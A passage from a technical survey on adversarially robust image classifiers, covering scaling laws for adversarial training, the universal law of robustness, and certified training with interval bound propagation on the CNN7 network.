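According to the theory, a transformer might need more data under attack than in ordinary training because a strong attacker can remove the advantage of attention. The theory doesn't show that a transformer needs more data than a convolutional network. Zhang and colleagues compare their upper bound on training time with an earlier one for simpler networks, but the bounds could differ even if the actual training times don't. Their main experiments vary N and the signal-to-noise ratio and confirm the predicted boundary, but they don't include a convolutional network for comparison.

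The theorem's assumptions are also far from the conditions in CIFAR-10. The theorem requires d, the number of values in a patch, to be larger than N² multiplied by further factors, where N is the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so N² is 2.5 billion, while a 2-by-2 colour patch has 12 values. The synthetic-data experiment used between 2 and 22 training examples.

### How far the evidence separates data from architecture

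The training recipe explanation has the best support, because several experiments changed the training while keeping the images fixed. Gradient clipping raised a pre-trained ViT-B from chance accuracy to 48% on CIFAR-10, and lighter augmentation and two smaller changes together added 13 points to XCiT-S on ImageNet. There is also good evidence that any network needs more data to become robust, since WRN-28-10 gains 9 to 21 points from synthetic images, depending on training length and early stopping. Transformers may need more data than other networks. The large rise in ViT-B/2's clean accuracy suggests this, but its gain in robust accuracy does not clearly exceed a WideResNet's.

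On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, WRN-70-16 scores 57.14% without added images and 70.69% with 50 million synthetic ones. ViT-B/2 scores 71.31% with the same synthetic images, but Wu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on it without them. They tested that version only with PGD-40, after training it for half as many epochs and without early stopping. The two WRN-70-16 scores also come from different training recipes, so the missing ViT-B/2 score would not be enough to compare how much each model gains from the added images.

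For the high-data comparison, nobody has reported a WRN-70-16 trained for 10,000 epochs on Wang and colleagues' images, so it is unclear how much of ViT-L/2's lead comes from longer training. There is also no series of ViTs trained on 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million distinct synthetic images to compare with the WideResNet series. If ViT-B/2 kept improving well past 500,000 images while a WideResNet with similar compute levelled off, that would be the clearest evidence that transformers in particular need more data. Each network would need its own tuned recipe, early stopping and enough epochs to use the larger sets.

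## Scaling studies: model size, data and compute

Larger networks, more training images and more compute all improve robust accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 each further gain requires far more resources than the last. Adversarial training on about a billion web images has beaten the previous best ImageNet result by more than 11 points. The fitted formulas for adversarial training cover only WideResNets, so they measure the effects of size and data much better than the effect of architecture.

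### How to fit a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss or accuracy from its number of parameters N, its number of training images D, or the compute used to train it. To fit one, researchers train networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, choose the form of the equation, and adjust its constants to match the results. They then test it on runs they left out of the fit.

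Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this for CIFAR-10 with more than 200 training runs. They trained only WideResNets, in eight sizes from WRN-28-4 (6 million parameters) to WRN-82-16 (316 million), on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Nearly every image appeared only once in a run, so D is roughly the number of distinct images. They also varied image quality, using three generators to make seven datasets with FIDs from 1.65 (the most realistic) to 35.54.

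With the fitted constants filled in, their main formula is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size and the second is the loss due to limited data. The third is a floor that remains however large N and D become. Poorer images raise the floor and also leave less to gain from adding more of them. A second fit converts loss to robust accuracy:

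accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The formula also predicted the loss accurately on two image sets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

### A worked prediction

Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, WRN-94-16, has 366 million parameters and saw 500 million images during training. Both numbers are beyond the range of the runs used for the fit. With an FID of 1.65, the formula gives

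L = 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.695 ≈ 0.736

The network's measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The close match to the prediction is partly luck. The formula predicts accuracy under PGD, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack, and the network trained on one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Rounding in the published constants can shift the prediction by about another point. Still, an error of one or two points is small for a network this far outside the range used to fit the formula.

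The floor makes up four fifths of the predicted loss, so doubling the parameters would add only about 0.7 points of accuracy, and doubling the images about 0.8. With unlimited parameters and images from the same generator, accuracy would reach only about 84%.

### Balancing size and data

Adversarial training with TRADES and ten attack steps takes as much compute per image as 27 forward passes through the network, 21 for the attack and six for the weight update. Ordinary training takes about three. For WideResNets, the adversarial training total is roughly 7,822 · N · D operations, where N is the model size and D is the number of training images. Increasing N and D at about the same rate gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. With low-quality images, more of the compute should go into a larger network, because extra images help less.

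By this formula, the previous record holder on CIFAR-10, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same compute to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images. It scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the WRN-70-16. Some of the gain may come from the smaller network's deeper, narrower shape, which did well in the single-component experiments, and from better generators for some of its images. The formula can't separate these effects because it treats all WideResNets with the same N alike.

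Training a network half the optimal size to the same loss takes only about 10% more compute, and the smaller network then needs less compute to run.

To train WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues combined 100 million images from each of their three best generators and used many of the images more than once. They trained another network on synthetic images alone, using each image once, and it reached 71.7%, also above the previous record.

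### The predicted ceiling and the human study

With perfect synthetic data (an FID of 0) and unlimited N and D, only the 0.48 in the last term remains, which corresponds to 89.8% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% and estimate that reaching it would take around 10^30 operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for WRN-94-16. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs available in 2024.

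The exact ceiling is uncertain because no network in the study came close to it. A second formula that fits the same experiments about as well has a floor of 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to 86.8%. FID is also an imperfect measure of how useful generated data is, since a generator that copied the training set would have an FID near 0 without adding any new images.

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals. The people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images, roughly 25 points lower than on the originals. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

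Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, for example labeling an image "dog" when the original showed a horse. Excluding the invalid images raises WRN-94-16's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

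This is good evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see in a CIFAR-10 image, contrary to the benchmark's assumption. The 90% figure for human accuracy is less certain. The three raters also misclassified roughly a tenth of the unattacked originals, so about three points of the ten-point shortfall come from images that were already hard to classify. The attack also targeted the network. An attack designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further, while attacks on a less robust network might fool people less often. The human estimate could therefore be close to the scaling law's ceiling by coincidence.

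Label-changing images explain only some of the differences between people and robust networks. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Seventeen other robust networks matched a participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. The networks therefore made many errors on images that people found fairly clear. Because the images were newly generated rather than slightly perturbed photographs, the result does not give a human ceiling for the ImageNet benchmark.

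### More compute on limited data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion about compute a few months earlier. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 in four sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and ran each setup with and without 1 million synthetic images. They then divided the range of compute into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack score in each, and fitted

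accuracy = C · (compute)^0.01

With this exponent, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of about 2.4 points for WRN-94-16 if the compute is split evenly between size and new images. By both estimates, compute alone improves robustness very slowly. Both studies also found synthetic data useful. In Debenedetti and colleagues' runs, accuracy rose faster with compute when synthetic images were available, and network size then mattered more than the choice of loss.

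The exponent of 0.01 is a poor guide to the effect of larger datasets because no run used more than 1 million synthetic images. Much of the extra compute therefore went into repeated images or stronger training attacks. The best network scored only 60.14%. Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce a published WRN-70-16 result, reaching 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58% with what they believed was the same setup. Small training details can thus matter more than a tenfold increase in compute.

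### Adversarial training on a billion images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained ViTs with up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 billion images. Its method, AdvXL, reduces the compute needed by splitting training into two stages. The long first stage uses small images, typically 112 by 112 pixels, and one or two attack steps. The short second stage uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and three attack steps. For a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, shrinking the first-stage images cut that stage's compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Skipping the second stage lowered it by 13.2 points.

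Most web images have captions instead of class labels. To train on them, AdvXL uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The text encoder stays fixed while the image network learns to match each attacked image to its caption.

The largest AdvXL network, ViT-g/14, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, with 83.9% clean accuracy. The previous best was 59.6%, from a Swin-L that used about a twelfth of the compute. RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard does not list the AdvXL models, so its top entry is well below the best published result. ViT-g/14 also scored 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks, which it was not trained against. The previous best for a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks was 56.2%.

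A series of smaller runs partly separates the effects of model, data and schedule. All of them also used the standard ImageNet training set. The last column gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | Added dataset | Images seen in first stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256M | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256M | 74.8% | 54.7% |
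| ViT-H/14 | none | 256M | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13M images) | 256M | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789M | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789M | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56B | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12B | 83.3% | 68.2% |

For ViT-L/16, adding ImageNet-21K without training for longer gained 1.4 points, and tripling the length of the first training stage gained another 2.2. A larger network helped little without the extra data. Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H, which has twice as many parameters, gained 0.2 points on ImageNet alone and 2.2 with ImageNet-21K. The last row is 6.0 points above the one before it, but the network, dataset and schedule all changed at once, so the table can't show which mattered most.

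### Ordinary training on large datasets

Large datasets alone do not produce this kind of robustness. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary CLIP model trained on 400 million images. It classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but 0% under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. They also trained a larger model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B with adversarial training from the start. It classified 74.8% of clean images correctly and 60.0% under the same attacks. Both models worked "zero-shot", comparing images with the names of the classes without training on ImageNet's labels. The models also differ in size and data, but neither difference is a plausible explanation for a 60-point gap when the ordinary model has no robustness.

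In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 public models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with colour shifts, geometric masks, image corruptions and artistic versions of the classes. None of these tests uses gradients or limits the perturbation to a small ball, so they measure a different kind of robustness. The failure rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

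The larger models had usually trained on more data, so the separate estimates for size and data partly measure the same effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both variables together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points and the effect of size stayed at 12.5 points. The models also differed in architecture, training objective and data quality, so these figures describe a trend among public models and may not match the effect of changing one variable alone. A model can do well on all of these tests and still have no robust accuracy on RobustBench.

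Compute can also go into running a model instead of training it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute at inference can greatly improve the robustness of vision-language models, provided their training has prepared them to use it. Its experiments mostly used small models.

### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, offer a theoretical reason why robust networks may need to be large. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each a list of d numbers, and the labels contain some noise. If the model's training error is clearly below the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

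√(nd / p)

up to logarithmic factors. The smaller this constant is, the more robust the model. Fitting n examples normally takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays small takes about nd.

The proof starts with a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, such a function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs in high dimension d, so the probability that it matches n noisy labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The probability that a family of M functions contains one that fits is at most M times that. A family with p parameters behaves roughly like one with log M ≈ p, so a good fit is likely only if p is at least about nd/L².

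The argument depends on how many different functions a family contains, not on how they are built. It applies to any family whose outputs vary smoothly with its parameters, as long as the parameters are not enormous. In their version for deep networks, Bubeck and Sellke allow skip connections and count each shared weight, as in a convolutional layer, only once. The law therefore sets a minimum size for robust fitting but gives no reason to prefer one family over another of the same size.

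MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so nd is 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke argue that real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150 in place of 784, the law implies 1 to 10 million parameters. This estimate is roughly the right size, since robust accuracy in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments jumped to about 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million.

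The estimate for ImageNet is 10 to 100 billion parameters, which would make every current robust network too small. However, this estimate is based on 14 million images, while the benchmark's training set has 1.3 million. With the smaller number, the estimate falls to between 1 and 10 billion, and AdvXL's ViT-g/14 is at the lower end of that range.

Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative. The law concerns Euclidean distance and training error, whereas the benchmarks mostly measure ℓ∞ robustness on test images. It also applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, so it may not apply when training is stopped early. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images may never fit them that closely.

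*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) later extended the law to any data within a bounded region, with a weaker bound of order √(n/p). It also proved a second bound, of order n^(1/d), that holds however many parameters the network has. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 images of d = 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so in practice the second bound rules out very little. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) began to connect these bounds to robustness on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. Its analysis also treats networks as general smooth functions and does not distinguish convolution from attention.

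### Comparing families with scaling laws

To compare two architecture families, researchers would need to fit a scaling law to each, using the same data and attack. One family could have a constant advantage at every size, an advantage that grows with size, or a higher ceiling. A single pair of networks can't distinguish these cases, and a law fitted only to WideResNets can't show whether its ceiling comes from the data, the attack or the architecture. The formula for compute also differs between families, since ViT-B/2 performs about 1.8 times as many operations per parameter as WRN-70-16.

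The WideResNet law may not hold for ViTs. It predicts about 73% accuracy under PGD for a network with ViT-L/2's size and the same number and quality of training images. The ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs scored 74.97% under the stronger AutoAttack, but its training recipe also differed, so architecture may not be the cause of the higher score.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* comes closest to comparing how two architecture families scale under one protocol. It includes ViT and ConvNeXt at two scales, with the same two-stage recipe and PGD attack.

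| Training data | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.5% (ViT-B/16) | 54.2% (ConvNeXt-B) |
| ImageNet and LAION-400M | 62.2% (ViT-L/16) | 58.5% (ConvNeXt-L) |

ConvNeXt led ViT by 1.7 points at the smaller scale and trailed it by 3.7 at the larger one. This suggests that ViTs gain more from scale, but ViT-L has about 3.6 times as many parameters as ViT-B, while ConvNeXt-L has only 2.2 times as many as ConvNeXt-B. The training recipe also came from earlier work on ViTs, and shrinking the images may suit some architectures better than others. Swin could not use the recipe unchanged because its last feature map became smaller than its attention window. A fairer test would train both families at three or more matched levels of compute, vary data and model size separately, and tune the recipe for each family.

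## Certified training with interval bounds, and why a plain seven-layer network is standard

Deeper and larger networks usually do better on empirical benchmarks, but certified training mostly uses CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network without residual connections. Interval bounds are fast to compute, but they loosen quickly as layers are added. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained with these bounds reach about 35% certified accuracy, roughly half the empirical robust accuracy of the top leaderboard entry.

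### Passing a box through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in a network. It starts with the box of all allowed inputs, whose centre c is the image and whose radius r is ε for every pixel value. A layer with weights W and biases b turns this box into one with

c′ = W · c + b and r′ = |W| · r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Absolute values are necessary because an attacker can move each input in whichever direction pushes the output further. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval:

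l = max(0, c′ − r′) and u = max(0, c′ + r′)

The next layer starts from the centre (l + u)/2 and the radius (u − l)/2. At the last layer, IBP bounds the difference between each wrong class's score and the correct class's score. If every upper bound is below zero, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The limits are always valid but often too wide, because IBP treats units as if they varied independently. Suppose x lies between −ε and ε, one layer makes two copies of x, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The difference is always 0, but IBP keeps only the interval [−ε, ε] for each copy, so it bounds the difference by [−2ε, 2ε].

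Such errors accumulate from layer to layer and can stop IBP from certifying a robust network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the correct one. IBP's upper bound on the wrong class's score minus the correct one's is 0.6, and because this is above zero, IBP fails to certify the network.

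### Training on the bounds

IBP training puts the upper bounds on the score differences into the usual cross-entropy loss. The resulting loss is at least as large as the loss any allowed attack could cause. Training starts with ε near 0 and raises it gradually because the bounds of an untrained network are very wide.

Tighter bounds exist, but training on them usually produces worse networks. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, cite earlier work that blames the resulting loss functions, which can be discontinuous and very sensitive to small changes in the weights. IBP is easier to optimise, but it costs a lot of clean accuracy. Two newer methods reduce that cost by combining IBP with attacks:

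- SABR first runs PGD to find a damaging input. It then applies IBP to a small box of radius λε around that input, shifted if necessary to stay within the threat model. With λ = 1 this is IBP training, and with λ = 0 it is adversarial training.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP, where L_adv is the loss on an attacked image.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) introduced MTL-IBP, in which a coefficient α sets the weight of the interval-bound loss. On CIFAR-10, the best α was between 0.001 and 0.01 for perturbations of 2/255 and about 0.5 for 8/255, so small perturbations need only a light interval penalty.

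Training with either loss doesn't guarantee robustness, so a separate verifier has to certify the trained network. A complete verifier uses branch and bound. It first computes tighter bounds than IBP's. If these are still too loose to prove robustness, it picks a ReLU whose input could be either negative or positive and considers the two cases separately. The ReLU is linear within each case, which tightens the bounds. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found an adversarial example or reached the time limit, which is often 1,000 seconds per image.

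Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so verification is practical only when few ReLUs are undecided. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, *CTBENCH* reports about a third as many undecided ReLUs in an IBP-trained network as in an adversarially trained one. For a CNN7 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images.

Branch and bound raises certified accuracy most when ε is small. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the original MTL-IBP networks reach certified accuracies of 51.35% at ε = 2/255 and 34.64% at ε = 8/255 with less compute-intensive verification, and 63.24% and 35.44% with branch and bound.

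### The seven layers of CNN7

| Layer | Operation | Output for a CIFAR image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-by-3 convolution, 64 filters | 32 × 32 × 64 |
| 2 | 3-by-3 convolution, 64 filters | 32 × 32 × 64 |
| 3 | 3-by-3 convolution, 128 filters, halves the resolution | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| 4 | 3-by-3 convolution, 128 filters | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| 5 | 3-by-3 convolution, 128 filters | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| 6 | Fully connected | 512 |
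| 7 | Fully connected | 10 |

Batch normalisation and a ReLU follow each of the first six layers. These sizes imply about 17.2 million parameters, of which 16.8 million are in layer 6. CNN7 is shallow but not especially small, with more parameters than PreActResNet-18 and about half as many as WRN-28-10.

Mao and colleagues trace CNN7 to a 2018 paper on IBP training and a 2020 paper on CROWN-IBP, which computes tighter bounds for the final output. In 2021, Shi and colleagues added batch normalisation, an initialisation that stops the bounds from growing between layers, and a penalty that limits them early in training. These changes also made training much shorter. Later work on SABR and MTL-IBP kept the network and the training setup, as did *CTBENCH*. A few methods used a four-layer network instead, but in 2026 Kaulen and colleagues described CNN7 as the de facto standard.

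As with WideResNets in adversarial training, a shared network makes published scores easier to compare. Verification time is another reason to keep the same network. Kaulen and colleagues needed about 1,300 hours to verify ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, an average of 47 seconds per image. Verifying a much larger network could take far longer.

### Bound tightness

Mao and colleagues measure the looseness of IBP with a ratio called tightness:

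τ = (radius of the smallest box that contains all true outputs) / (radius of IBP's box)

If τ is 1, IBP is exact, and if τ is near 0, its bounds are almost useless. For a network with only linear layers, the two radii are

|W_L ⋯ W₁| · ε and |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| · ε

The first expression multiplies the weight matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel, which they can't do in the second. For example, x − x has a true radius of 0 but an IBP radius of 2ε, so τ = 0. In a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues apply the same formula to the units active for a given image, which is accurate for small boxes.

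For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and d units between them, τ is provably about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 with 500 units. The true output is a sum of d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so it grows like √d. IBP adds up the absolute values of those terms, so its sum grows like d.

Depth has a much larger effect, because each additional pair of layers multiplies the tightness by another such factor. If every hidden layer has at least 500 units, the theorem limits τ to at most about 0.0002 for seven layers and 5 × 10⁻¹² for eighteen. The initial scale of the weights has no effect because it cancels in the ratio.

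Training on IBP bounds must make the network tighter, which restricts what it can learn. For τ to equal 1 in a two-layer linear network, all paths from a given input to a given output must change that output in the same direction. In a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, this generally leaves only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix free. Mao and colleagues measured the effect on a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

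| Training | τ at 2/255 | Clean accuracy | τ at 8/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 0.950 | 48.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 0.977 | 42.2% |

Tighter networks are less accurate on clean images at both perturbation sizes. At small ε, *CTBENCH* found that the methods with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, because branch and bound could make up for looser bounds.

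### Why moderate depth and large width do best

By this theory, both width and depth loosen the bounds of an untrained network, but width does so far more slowly. After training, a wider network can have tighter bounds. Suppose images vary in only k independent ways, although each has d values. A linear layer with k units can pass on all the information in an image, but each unit has to mix many inputs. When a second layer reconstructs the original values, IBP's radius is about 0.64k times the input radius. With d units, the first layer can copy every value, and the radius doesn't grow.

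To test these predictions, Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. IBP-certified accuracy rose up to seven layers and then fell. Beyond seven layers, training also produced tighter networks, which suggests that it restricted the weights more to offset the extra depth. When they varied CNN7's width from 0.5 to 16 times the standard, accuracy rose throughout, with diminishing returns.

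These experiments measured accuracy on the training images, which shows how well a network can fit the data but not how well it does on new images. The initialisation and schedule also came from earlier work on seven-layer networks, so they may have favoured that depth. On test images, doubling the width had a smaller effect.

| Benchmark | Training | Certified accuracy, CNN7 | Certified accuracy, twice as wide |
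|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% |
| | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% |

Mao and colleagues write that width helped in every setting, but IBP at 8/255 is a small exception. A narrow network benefited much more. Widening the hidden layers of a fully connected MNIST network from 100 to 400 units raised its certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%. CNN7 is probably already wide enough to get most of this benefit.

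IBP training's preference for width over depth is the opposite of what most adversarial training experiments on residual networks found. Both results can hold because IBP has to bound the network layer by layer, while an attack only has to run it.

### Residual networks and vision transformers

IBP can bound almost any network, including one with residual connections, but those connections keep the intervals wide. A residual block outputs x + F(x), and IBP adds the radius of F(x) to the radius of x, so the block's output interval is never narrower than its input interval. If F(x) = −x/2, for example, the true output radius is half the input radius, but IBP computes 1.5 times the input radius.

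*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) found that the IBP loss of an untrained PreActResNet-18 was more than 10¹⁰ times that of CNN7 or a five-layer version, CNN5. Ordinary IBP training did not work on the PreActResNet-18 with the short schedule common in fast adversarial training. MTL-IBP also failed to produce a useful number of IBP certificates at 8/255. If α, the weight on the interval term, is tiny, the term has almost no influence once the bounds have shrunk a little, and if α is larger, the loss explodes.

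A variant called Exp-IBP was more successful, with IBP certifying almost 20% of validation images. It multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

With α = 0.1, an IBP loss that is 10¹⁰ times larger makes the product only 10 times larger. Residual networks can therefore learn from interval bounds, but their certified accuracy in this experiment was still well below CNN7's usual 35%. The short schedule, which had no warm-up or gradual increase in ε, probably accounts for some of the difference.

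The same experiments tested whether an interval penalty improves *empirical* robustness when training uses a single-step attack, which takes little compute. On PreActResNet-18, the penalty prevented the sudden collapse of robustness at large perturbations on CIFAR-10. At 24/255, the network was more robust under AutoAttack than one trained with five-step PGD, but the penalty greatly reduced robustness at 12/255. It worked better on CNN7 and CNN5, whose interval bounds start out much smaller.

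Vision transformers are also hard to bound with intervals. Attention weights always sum to 1, but IBP bounds each one separately. If there are two weights and each lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the bounds allow a sum from 0.8 to 1.2. Attention also multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which widens the intervals. Splitting ReLUs doesn't help with a softmax, so a complete verifier needs other ways to divide the problem.

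Verification tools have nevertheless moved beyond small, plain networks. De Palma and colleagues noted in 2023 that verifiers had scaled to networks the size of VGG16, which has 16 layers. The benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, have included small residual networks and small vision transformers. The competition compares verifiers on a fixed set of problems, so its results are not certified accuracies and don't rank architectures. Kaulen and colleagues, like *CTBENCH*, trained only plain convolutional networks, so their results don't show how well a residual network or vision transformer would do with a certified training recipe tuned for it.

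### Current results and the effect of tuning

Certified training trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report one point on that trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues instead mapped the whole trade-off for each method. They ran an automated search over 300 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the training schedule and the weight on the interval loss, and kept those that no other combination beat on both measures.

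The table compares *CTBENCH*'s results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with similar points on Kaulen and colleagues' curves. EDAC is an improved form of adversarial training.

| ε | Training | *CTBENCH*, clean | *CTBENCH*, under attack | *CTBENCH*, certified | Kaulen and colleagues, clean | Kaulen and colleagues, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
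| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% | – | – |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
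| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% | – | – |

At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than the older methods. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the best overall curve, and well-tuned IBP, which dates from 2018, is about as good as any later method. These results are somewhat optimistic because both studies chose settings on the test set, as is common in the field. When Kaulen and colleagues instead used separate validation images to choose settings at 2/255, every curve was worse.

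Tuning can matter more than the architectural changes that earlier studies tested. It raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 by 3.83 points, while doubling the width of a SABR network added 0.44. One of Kaulen and colleagues' standard-width SABR networks has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, both higher than for Mao and colleagues' double-width network (79.89% and 63.28%). If two architectures are each trained with only one set of hyperparameters, a difference of less than a point is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

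Kaulen and colleagues also repeated the search at 2/255 for CNN5, a nine-layer CNN9, and narrow and wide versions of CNN7 with half and twice as many filters. The wide CNN7 did very well across the whole trade-off, which supports the case for width. But more than half of the best SABR networks, mainly those with high certified accuracy, were standard CNN7s, as were three of the best MTL-IBP networks. One of the best MTL-IBP networks and one of the best CROWN-IBP networks were CNN5s. They don't name CNN9 or the narrow CNN7 among the best for any method. They call the experiment preliminary, and its limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured smaller networks.

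The theory of bound tightness doesn't depend on tuning, and the tuned comparison is consistent with moderate depth working best. The evidence that seven layers is better than five or nine is much weaker than the evidence for moderate depth.

SortNet, a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant, still has about five points more certified accuracy at 8/255 than any of the tuned CNN7 networks. De Palma and colleagues' 2023 comparison lists it at 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%, well below that of SABR and MTL-IBP. So although CNN7 is the standard for training with interval bounds, it is not the best certified architecture at every ε.

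### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same ε

Certified training leaves little uncertainty about a CNN7's true robustness. In *CTBENCH*, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is 3.28 points for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 0.61 points at 8/255. For IBP, the gap is at most 0.2 points.

Certified training lowers empirical robustness compared with the best adversarial training on the same network. EDAC's accuracy under attack is 8.01 points above MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 and 7.07 points above it at 8/255. Clean accuracy drops more, by 10 points at 2/255 and 25 points at 8/255.

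How IBP training compares with PGD training in empirical robustness depends on ε and the dataset. In 2024, De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 for 160 epochs with IBP or ten-step PGD and tested both versions with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, PGD training gave much higher accuracy under attack at 8/255 (40.14% against 29.43%), but IBP training gave higher accuracy at 24/255 (16.73% against 15.14%), where IBP bounds also certified 16.56% of images. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, accuracy under attack was 6.15% with PGD training and 3.78% with IBP training.

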